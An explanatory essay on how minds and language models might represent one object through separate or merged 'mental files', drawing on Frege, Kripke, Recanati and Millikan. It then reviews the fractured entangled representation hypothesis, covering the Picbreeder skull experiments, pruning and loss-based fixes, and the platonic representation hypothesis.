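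## Two mental files for one thing

People can also have two separate representations of one object. For example, someone may know facts about the evening star and facts about the morning star without realising that both are Venus. Philosophers have asked since 1892 what such a person is missing, and what changes in their mind when they learn the truth. On one view the two representations merge, and on another they stay separate but become linked.

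### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star, and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. The logician Gottlob Frege asked why a statement like "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative when "Hesperus is Hesperus" is not. The puzzle comes from three claims that each seem plausible:

1. A name contributes nothing to the meaning of a sentence except the object it names.
2. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same object.
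3. A rational person who understands both sentences can accept "Hesperus is Hesperus" and doubt "Hesperus is Phosphorus".

If the first two claims are true, the sentences have the same meaning, and it is hard to see how anyone who understands both could doubt only one. Frege rejected the first claim. He held that a name has both a reference, the object it names, and a sense, the way it presents that object. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts his comparison with a telescope pointed at the moon. The moon corresponds to the reference, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on an observer's retina to that person's private idea. Several speakers can grasp the same sense, just as several observers can use the same telescope.

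Frege thought of senses as descriptions, such as "the bright object in the west after sunset". Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, argues that not all senses can be descriptions. Many people can use the name "Cicero" although the best description they can offer is "a famous Roman orator", which fits several people. Someone can also look at an object while touching it, mistake it for two, and have no adequate description of either.

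The two representations can share a name. Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) describes Peter, who hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and agrees that "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, Peter hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, who is in fact the same man. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he concludes that there were two men with the same name and agrees that "Paderewski had no musical talent".

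Descriptions don't need to differ either. In another of Kripke's cases, Pierre learns the name "Londres" in France and "London" in England, and thinks that Londres is pretty and London is not. The problem remains even if Pierre associates the same identifying properties with both names. Kripke offered no solution but suggested that our usual ways of reporting beliefs may break down in such cases.

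Counting names is therefore an unreliable way to count representations. A language model, too, might connect one name to two separate sets of facts.

### Mental files

A popular explanation is that Peter has two mental files for Paderewski. A mental file is a store of information that a person treats as being about one object. In Belleri and Palmira's *Conversation with François Recanati* (2014), a "Frege case" is one in which a person unknowingly has two files for the same object.

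*Mental Files* (Goodman, 2024) traces the idea to the early 1970s and recounts an illustration John Perry gave in 1980. On the first day of class, a teacher writes a card for each student. One card records that the student sits to the teacher's left, was born in Ottumwa and is wearing a red sweater. Later the teacher erases the entry about the seat and changes the last entry to "once wore a red sweater". It is still the same card, although its contents have changed.

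Files explain which facts a person can combine. If "is bald" and "is well-read" are both in the Cicero file, the person can conclude that some bald man is well-read. They can't conclude this if "is well-read" is in a separate Tully file, even though Tully was another name for Cicero.

A file is about an object because it has the right external connection to it, not because its contents are accurate. As Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain in *Making AI Intelligible*, a file about Lucie could contain nothing but errors and still be about her. Recanati describes the external connection as a relation that lets a person gain information from the object, such as seeing it or hearing about it from others.

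On this view, two files for one object aren't always a mistake. Suppose you watch a man cutting his grass and recognise him as the linguist Noam Chomsky. You have a temporary file for the man you are looking at and a permanent file for Chomsky, each with its own source of information. Recanati calls a permanent file that takes in information from any source an encyclopedia entry. An object should have only one encyclopedia entry, so Peter's two Paderewski files reflect a mistake.

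It is unclear how closely a file depends on one source. People often combine what they see with what others tell them, which suggests that one file holds both kinds of information. Goodman reports that Recanati's book *Mental Files* (2012) favoured finely divided files, while later work, including *Mental Files in Flux* (2016), allows for longer-lasting files but treats their temporary stages as more basic.

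### Merging and linking

In 1974 the philosopher P. F. Strawson compared a person's knowledge to a map. Each dot stands for an object, and each line from it stands for something the person believes about that object. Learning that Hesperus is Phosphorus removes one of the two dots and transfers its lines to the other. If one dot has ten lines, the other has eight, and three beliefs appear on both, the remaining dot has 15 lines.

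Merging is efficient because it removes duplicates and lets the person record any new fact about Venus only once. This picture also explains how someone can learn something from an identity statement without adding a new fact about the object. The person reorganises the information they already have.

But a merger is hard to undo. Millikan (1997), in *Images of Identity*, imagines a historian announcing that Cicero was not Tully after all. Someone who has merged the two now has all the information attached to one dot. To divide it correctly, they would have to remember or guess where they had learned each item.

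Linking avoids this problem. Following Perry, Recanati describes linking as an operation that lets information flow between two files while keeping them distinct. Removing the link stops the flow and leaves both files intact, so linking is safer when someone is unsure whether the files are about the same thing. In Perry's account, people keep the files separate when an identification is tentative and sometimes merge them when it is firm.

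Recanati also argues that two files may still have separate sources of information. You can keep watching the man in the garden after you recognise him, so the temporary file still has a purpose.

Recanati's lecture *Linking or merging?* also gives a defence of merging. According to this defence, recognition begins with two files and ends with a single file that draws on both sources, and the case for linking overlooks that second stage. But people can often correct a recent misidentification. If you took the gardener for Chomsky and he turns out to be someone else, you can usually discard what you have just seen without losing what you already knew about Chomsky. That is easier to explain if the two sets of information stayed separate for at least a while.

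### The regress

A link cannot simply be one more belief. Consider this argument:

1. Cicero is bald.
2. Tully is well-read.
3. Cicero is Tully.
4. Therefore, someone is bald and well-read.

The third premise helps only if "Cicero" refers to the same person there as in the first premise, and "Tully" to the same person as in the second. If the thinker needs further premises to establish this, those premises use the names again, and connecting the new uses with the old ones takes still more premises, without end. So at some point the thinker has to treat two uses of a name as about the same object without a separate belief that they are.

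By this argument, identity beliefs can't explain every case in which a thinker combines information. The argument doesn't rule out links, as long as a link is a mechanism that moves information and not another sentence that the thinker has to interpret. Recanati therefore uses both a presumption of sameness within a file and links that provide sameness between files.

Two of Recanati's students, Michael Murez and Gregory Bochner, objected that this is circular, because a person has to judge that information is about an object before putting it in that object's file. Recanati answers that the simplest files don't depend on judgment. For example, the visual system can automatically collect the colour and movement of an object it is tracking. Links between these simple files then produce the richer ones that people use in judgments.

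### Coordination

In *Semantic Relationism* (2007), Kit Fine calls the presumed kind of sameness "coordination". It relates two uses of a representation without requiring a third thing, such as a file, that both belong to. Recanati quotes Fine's test for it. If someone says "Cicero is an orator" and later "Cicero was honest", intending the same use of the name, a listener who asks whether these are the same man has not understood. The question would be sensible if the second sentence were "Tully was honest".

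Coordination may not divide representations into separate groups. The philosopher Ángel Pinillos gives the example of people who debated whether to investigate both Hesperus and Phosphorus and then, on discovering that they are the same planet, sent probes "there". Anyone who understands this knows that "there" refers to the same place as "Hesperus" and to the same place as "Phosphorus". But one can understand the first half of the story without knowing that Hesperus is Phosphorus. So coordination, like similarity above a threshold, is not transitive, whereas being in the same file is.

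Recanati replies that sharing a file is only one way for two uses to be coordinated. "There" could belong to a third file that includes the other two. This saves the theory, but it means we can't count files by coordination alone.

Others doubt that files are needed at all. Goodman and Aidan Gray propose "filing without files", the view that the mind sorts representations by treating some as being about the same thing, without putting them in containers. Tałasiewicz argues, by contrast, that files are particular things in the mind and explain details that relations between representations can't.

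### Sameness in use

Millikan asks how an outside observer could discover which representations a mind treats as being of the same thing. The mind could mark sameness in many ways, such as using the same dot twice, two symbols with the same shape, a mental equals sign, or cells that fire at the same moment. It could also use a strong connection that makes two units active together, like Christmas lights on one string.

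Finding one of these patterns doesn't show that your mind uses the likeness between the two representations. You might see the same apple twice and respond in exactly the same way each time without recognising it as the same apple.

Millikan holds that to recognise sameness is to be disposed to use two representations together in inference. Suppose you believe that A is smaller than B and that C is smaller than D. You can conclude that A is smaller than D only if you take B and C to be the same thing. A marker counts as a sameness marker because it controls which of these inferences the system makes.

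Millikan therefore doubts that an equals sign differs from a merger. If a mind treats "Cicero" and "Tully" as interchangeable everywhere, they are in effect one mental word with two shapes. An equals sign still differs from a merger if the system can remove it and recover the old groups. Millikan considers a mind that logs its identity judgments so that it can undo them, as a word processor undoes edits, but thinks this is psychologically implausible for people.

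### One file for two people

The reverse error is confusion, where one file contains information about two objects. This produces false conclusions, whereas having two files for one object prevents a person from drawing some true ones. In *Confusion* (2002), Joseph Camp imagines Fred, who has an ant colony with two large ants but thinks there is only one. If Fred sees one ant limp and later sees the other eat, he will conclude that a limping ant has eaten.

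It is unclear which ant Fred's beliefs are about. Camp denied that "Charley" simply refers to one ant or the other, and looked for a way to assess Fred's reasoning without giving these beliefs ordinary truth values. Gareth Evans discussed a bather who mistakes two minnows for one, and held that the bather has no thought about a particular minnow. Millikan replied that the thought may be about both fish, and becomes empty only if it mixes up a great many fish.

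Evans also described a case in which a file gradually comes to be about a different person. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first, most of the important information in their Turnip file comes from the man who left. As they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source, and the name comes to refer to him.

### What would count as a file in a network

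Most philosophical work on files and names in AI is about what a system's output refers to. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that names in a language model's text can refer to the people they name because the model inherited those names from human writing. Cappelen and Dever apply mental files to an imaginary credit-scoring network. They treat the information the network receives about Lucie as a file, which refers to Lucie if she is its dominant source. Which source counts as dominant depends partly on the interests of the people who use the output.

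These theories help explain whom an output is about, but not how many representations of that person the network has. Two latents could both refer to Lucie without the network combining the information they carry. Millikan's question about use is more helpful for counting files inside a network.

Suppose a language model learns from one set of documents that Nora Quist lives in Bergen, and from another that the novelist N. Vale won a prize in 2019. Later training teaches the model that N. Vale is Quist's pen name. Three tests could then help to show how it represents her:

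| Test | Two separate files | Two linked files | One merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given only one name, can the model use a fact it learned under the other? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can ablating a component stop this while each name still retrieves its own original facts? | Nothing to stop | Yes | No |
| If training then teaches that these are two people, without repeating the old facts, does each name keep the right ones? | Yes | Yes | No |

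The first test requires facts that appeared under only one name. If the training documents had given Quist's city under both names, the model could answer correctly from two unconnected copies of that fact. The model also has to answer without first writing out the connection.

A failure on the first test is harder to interpret, because using a link may take two lookups in a row, and models often fail at this. An experimenter could patch in the model's own representation of Quist before the second lookup. If the model then answers "Bergen", it has the information about Quist but lacks a working connection from the pen name.

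The third test is the network version of the historian's announcement. An engineer can restore weights saved before the merger, but this also removes everything else the model has learned since. The weights contain no readable record of which document supplied which fact.

### Evidence from existing models

The best-known candidate for a merged representation is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The latent responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to photographs of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares such latents to "same-tracking", Millikan's term for the ability to recognise one thing through its different appearances. When researchers fixed the latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge.

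This shows that one latent responds to many presentations of the bridge and affects the output. It doesn't show that the model can learn a fact from one presentation and use it with another, which a shared file should make possible. The latent could respond to the bridge in every form while some facts about it remained tied to particular wordings.

There is more direct evidence of sameness markers for information within a prompt. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes earlier findings about sentences such as "The cup is blue and the bowl is green". Language models attach similar vectors, called binding IDs, to an object and its property, which keeps "cup" paired with "blue". Changing an object's activation along the relevant directions can make the model pair it with a different property. These vectors meet Millikan's condition because they control how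 the model combines information.

Steele and colleagues studied how models keep two conflicting properties of one object separate. A typical prompt stated that a cup was blue in reality and green in a painting. In the models they tested, at most four directions were enough to control which colour the model gave. Directions found with one kind of context, such as fiction, also worked for others, such as beliefs and past events. The models thus seem to have a general way of tagging information about one object so that contradictory facts don't get combined.

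Each object in these prompts had only one name, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can represent a person who believes that Cicero was bald and Tully was not. The tags also differ from a lasting file, because Steele and colleagues found that the model rereads the information from the prompt when a question requires it instead of keeping it in a permanent store.

### Where the analogy fails

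A person's mental file both keeps old information and takes in new information. A language model with fixed weights keeps the two separate, with what it learned in training in the weights and anything new in the prompt. If a prompt states that N. Vale is Nora Quist, the model may combine facts about them for the rest of that conversation, but the weights don't change, so the next conversation starts without the link.

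Recanati's way of telling files apart is also hard to apply to models trained only on text. A person can have separate files for an object based on seeing, hearing or remembering it, but these models receive all their information through writing. One could treat each name, language or document as a separate source, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one of these divisions. It fits models that also process images better, since a photograph and a caption are different sources of information about one object.

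In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that the information a model inherits from human language about a person or place is spread over many weights and activations, may overlap with information about other things, and becomes usable only in context. If so, the model may not have a separate file that holds this information. "Filing without files" suits networks better, because it requires only that the model use certain pieces of information together.

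Even this can be a matter of degree. In Strawson's picture, a fact that relates two people is available from either of them. But the reversal curse and edits that fail to propagate show that a language model can use a fact to answer one question and not another. A model could therefore treat Nora Quist and N. Vale as one person when asked where N. Vale lives, and as two people when asked who won the prize.

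## Does ordinary training fragment concepts?

A language model that can use a fact to answer one question but not another may have learned the fact in separate pieces. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to make models learn facts, skills and concepts this way. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis.

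A representation is fractured when a network uses disconnected mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts. For example, a model might count apples with one mechanism and bricks with another. A representation is entangled when concepts that should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, where each concept has a single mechanism and can change without affecting the others.

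Fractured pieces are usually not strict duplicates, because they do the same job on different inputs. Here are two small networks that both compute 2|x|:

- Fractured: f(x) = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a = b = 2
- Unified: f(x) = c × |x|, with c = 2

The fractured network has one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. If a rises from 2 to 3, its output at x = 1 becomes 3 but its output at x = −1 stays at 2, so the function is no longer symmetric. Raising c to 3 in the other network changes both outputs equally. The two networks behave identically until their weights change, for example through further training.

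### The Picbreeder experiment

Kumar and colleagues looked for this difference in networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws one picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can see everything the neuron does.

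The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took three networks from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time, each drawn by a small network. Visitors chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT combined and mutated those networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. The three networks drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple.
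2. They rearranged each network into ordinary layers, adding neurons that pass a value along unchanged wherever a connection skipped a layer. This didn't alter the computation. It was necessary because gradient training on the skull's original wiring got stuck in all three attempts.
3. They gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the colour of all 65,536 pixels.
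4. They compared the neurons' pictures in the evolved and trained networks. They also ran weight sweeps, which means varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture.

The trained skull looks the same as the evolved one, but the neurons that produce it are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 neurons produce a picture that doesn't already appear in an earlier layer. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the two halves don't match until the output layer.

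Sweeping a single weight in the evolved skull network could widen the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorted the picture and usually broke the symmetry. The butterfly gave similar results, and the trained network encoded the left and right wings separately. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained one, weights that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem, an example of entanglement. Kumar and colleagues chose the published sweeps to show each network at its best, but also released the rest.

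They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull. Symmetry is easy to inherit in these networks. For example, a neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 has the same value, about 0.56, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so any neuron whose only input is that neuron is symmetric too. Gradient descent, by contrast, fits both halves of the skull at once, and the loss doesn't reward using the same weights for both.

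### From pictures to large models

The argument that this matters for large models has four steps:

1. Networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal representations.
2. Gradient training on a fixed target tends to produce fractured, entangled ones.
3. Developers train large models in a similar way.
4. Large models are therefore likely to be worse than they could be at generalising, creating new things and learning continually.

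The two skull networks show that identical behaviour can come from different internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains the difference causally. Two representations can be equivalent on observed data but produce different results when someone intervenes. A weight sweep is one such intervention.

Three pictures are much weaker evidence that gradient training favours fracture. Picbreeder's users made thousands of pictures, and these three were among the notable successes. Kumar and colleagues reply that a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found factored representations to be common on the site. But a unified network had drawn each target, so a compact unified solution was guaranteed to exist, which is not true of most tasks.

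The networks also use activation functions such as sines and Gaussians, which are rare in other networks. When the researchers repeated the training with only ReLU neurons, the patterns were still irregular. They also checked whether the trained skull network was orderly in a different coordinate system. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, made its pictures only slightly more organised. Sweeping weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any coordinate system, still produced meaningless distortions.

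Training the network to produce only one picture is a more serious limitation, because it does little to favor treating the two halves as the same thing. Kumar and colleagues themselves ask whether a network trained on eight skulls, or trillions, might become unified.

### Changing the training method

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, compute a score from the weight sweeps. They change each nonzero weight by a fixed amount, one at a time, and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test.

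They then tried to raise the score by pruning. After training a network, they look for pairs of neurons in the same layer with similar pictures, delete one of each pair, and retrain. Repeating this reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. They compared the results with three standard pruning methods and tried two optimisers, Adam and the newer Muon:

| Method | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
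|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity pruning with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity pruning with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity pruning with Muon, more internal steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The evolved networks appear to score 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57, so the best trained networks reach roughly a third of those scores. The result was also fragile, since the organised patterns for the skull appeared with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. When Do and colleagues trained one network on all three pictures, pruning revealed no organised patterns. This counts against the hope that training on more pictures would unify the network, though a skull, a butterfly and an apple have less in common than eight skulls would.

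A weight that does nothing always passes the score's test, so a highly redundant network could score well without being unified. Also, under the printed instructions, the vision-language model answers whether the picture's meaning has changed, so its "yes" means the opposite of "yes" in the score's definition. The pruning rule targets neurons that do similar things on the same pixels. Separate neurons for the left and right wings would have dissimilar pictures, so the rule could leave that fracture in place.

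Do and colleagues also argue that unified solutions become a smaller share of all good solutions as networks get wider. This would be a concern for large models, but the calculation is unreliable. For a task with three basic patterns, it gives a share of about 0.3% at the best network size, yet the paper claims that unified solutions are essentially the only ones training can find at that size.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, change the loss instead. Two of the four researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also helped to propose the original hypothesis. Their method trains a small second network to compress and rebuild the activations of the main one, and adds its error to the main network's loss:

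loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

In one version, the second network has to compress each neuron's picture of 65,536 pixels into two numbers, plus a label for the neuron's layer and activation function. Regular pictures are easier to compress, so the added term favours them. The second network learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best, because otherwise it might learn to rebuild the irregular ones too.

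Some butterfly networks trained this way had far more symmetric neurons, though the results varied with the random seed. One of the successful networks had regular pictures, but it also had many redundant neurons and so represented some patterns more than once.

Sheppard and colleagues then tested small transformers on division modulo 97, which has 9,312 problems. They trained on half of the problems and counted the steps until the model solved 99% of the rest. With weight decay, the fastest version of their method lowered the median from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Without weight decay, it lowered the median from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never reached 99%. Some of the benefit may come from any pressure towards simpler activations, since in one version, a second network with fixed random weights lowered the 98,000-step median to 33,000. These experiments measured how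 fast the models generalised but did not measure how fractured they were.

Gradient descent can therefore find more regular representations, at least in small networks, if the loss or the wiring favours them. Kumar and colleagues had already avoided blaming gradient descent alone. They cite a 2011 study in which NEAT, given Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets, produced much larger networks than the site's users had. The evidence supports the narrower claim that training directly towards one fixed output doesn't reliably produce a unified representation.

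### Signs of fracture in language models

Language models differ from the skull networks in ways that should encourage sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, and its training text contains a vast number of examples of common concepts. But it also learns many subjects at once, which could work against sharing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to calculus before it can add reliably may develop separate arithmetic shortcuts for calculus.

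Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list, but failed in all three attempts to do the same with the words of a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

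Such failures are consistent with two separate mechanisms, but also with a single mechanism that fails on some inputs. In the word task, the model's tendency to write grammatical sentences could have disrupted a procedure that works for any list. Some two-step questions failed for a similar reason. The later layers could look up the fact, but they received the entity in a form they couldn't use.

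Correct answers don't settle the question either, because the network trained to draw the skull gets every pixel right. The hypothesis is compatible with excellent performance, so the great improvement in language models since GPT-3 doesn't refute it.

Looking inside models provides better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformer had learned many narrow rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. A unified representation would apply one rule everywhere on the board. But there is evidence against widespread fracture, such as the latents that large models share between languages. Sheppard and colleagues add that researchers have found orderly curves in language models' activations for counting, colours and days of the week,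 and suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of rare topics.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures something close to fracture. It treats each combination of a fact and a task, such as answering a multiple-choice question or verifying a statement, as a separate target. The researchers trained masks to find the parts of the model that matter for one combination, then measured how much intervening on those parts changed accuracy on other combinations. They adjusted accuracy for guessing, so 70% on questions with four options counts as (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.6.

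For facts about countries' languages, the average scores were between 0.15 and 0.18, with the change in any one combination capped at 1. The paper calls this overlap "entanglement". But when two tasks need the same fact, little overlap is a sign of fracture in Kumar and colleagues' sense. It isn't proof, because a mask might disable only the parts that retrieve the fact for one task and leave a shared copy intact.

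### The platonic representation hypothesis

On a more optimistic view, scale itself improves representations. Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that the representations of larger and better models converge towards one that reflects the statistical structure of the world, even when the models have different architectures or learn from different media. If this is right, arbitrary fractures might disappear with scale.

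Researchers test for convergence by comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs. Some scores compare only each input's nearest neighbours. For example, if 6 of the 10 photographs closest to a given photograph in one network are also among the 10 closest in the other, the overlap is 0.6. Other scores compare the whole arrangement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that researchers often compare every pair of layers and keep the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the correspondence between inputs, then corrected the scores for it.

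*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that, after this correction, the trend toward convergence with model size largely disappeared for three global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of inputs, but remained clear for three measures based on neighbours. Larger models agreed more on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Whether representations converge globally is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) shows that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence may still be real. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent alignment may be due to chance correlations, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

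Convergence wouldn't refute the fracture hypothesis, because two networks could be fractured in the same way. In the earlier example, the fractured network represents 1 and −1 as (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the unified network represents both as 1. Two copies of the fractured network would score as perfectly similar on every measure. To detect fracture by measuring similarity, researchers would need to compare against a network they already knew was unified.

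### Does fracture limit what models can do?

Even if large models are fractured, that may not make them worse. The weight sweeps suggest that the evolved networks would be easier to adapt, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether they learn a new picture faster than the trained networks do. They also couldn't measure generalisation to unseen pixels, because the training data included every pixel. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley on whether unified representations help networks avoid forgetting old material when they learn something new.

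Scale can improve generalisation without deliberate efforts to unify representations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts when given more data and parameters, as long as the training examples covered enough of the possible tasks. That condition may not hold in the subjects that Kumar and colleagues mainly worry about, which have little data, such as the frontiers of research.

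A factored representation may not be enough for good generalisation either. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) warns that a network that represents each factor separately does not automatically handle new combinations of them. The rest of the network also has to process the factors separately.

### How to test the hypothesis at scale

Nobody can inspect a language model's response to every input, so testing at scale requires a measure that doesn't rely on pictures. One candidate is gradient similarity, which was much higher in the cloned-language models that shared more between languages. Computing a gradient amounts to sweeping every weight at once over a very small range.

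The two networks that compute 2|x| show how this would work. In the fractured network, the slopes of the output with respect to a and b are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Their cosine similarity is 0, so adjusting the network to fit one input doesn't change its output at the other. In the unified network, the slope with respect to c is 1 at both inputs, and the cosine similarity is 1.

For a language model, researchers could compare the gradients from questions about adding apples, bricks and sums of money. They would also need control questions with the same wording and answer format but a different operation, because shared wording can also make gradients similar. They would have to decide in advance which contexts involve the same concept, since separate mechanisms are sometimes correct. For example, adding speeds close to that of light follows a different rule from adding apples.

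Gradients describe only small changes, so a second experiment should teach the model an invented operation with examples about apples, then test whether it can apply the operation to bricks. The researchers could also patch an intermediate result from one context into the other, while holding later components fixed so that backup components can't compensate and hide the effect.

The hypothesis would gain strong support if large models were equally accurate in two contexts but had nearly unrelated gradients for them, and if this predicted that new learning in one context would transfer poorly to the other. It would be weakened if gradient similarity and transfer rose with scale until changing the context made almost no difference, even for topics with little training data. It would matter much less in practice if fractured and unified models with the same initial accuracy learned new tasks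 equally well.
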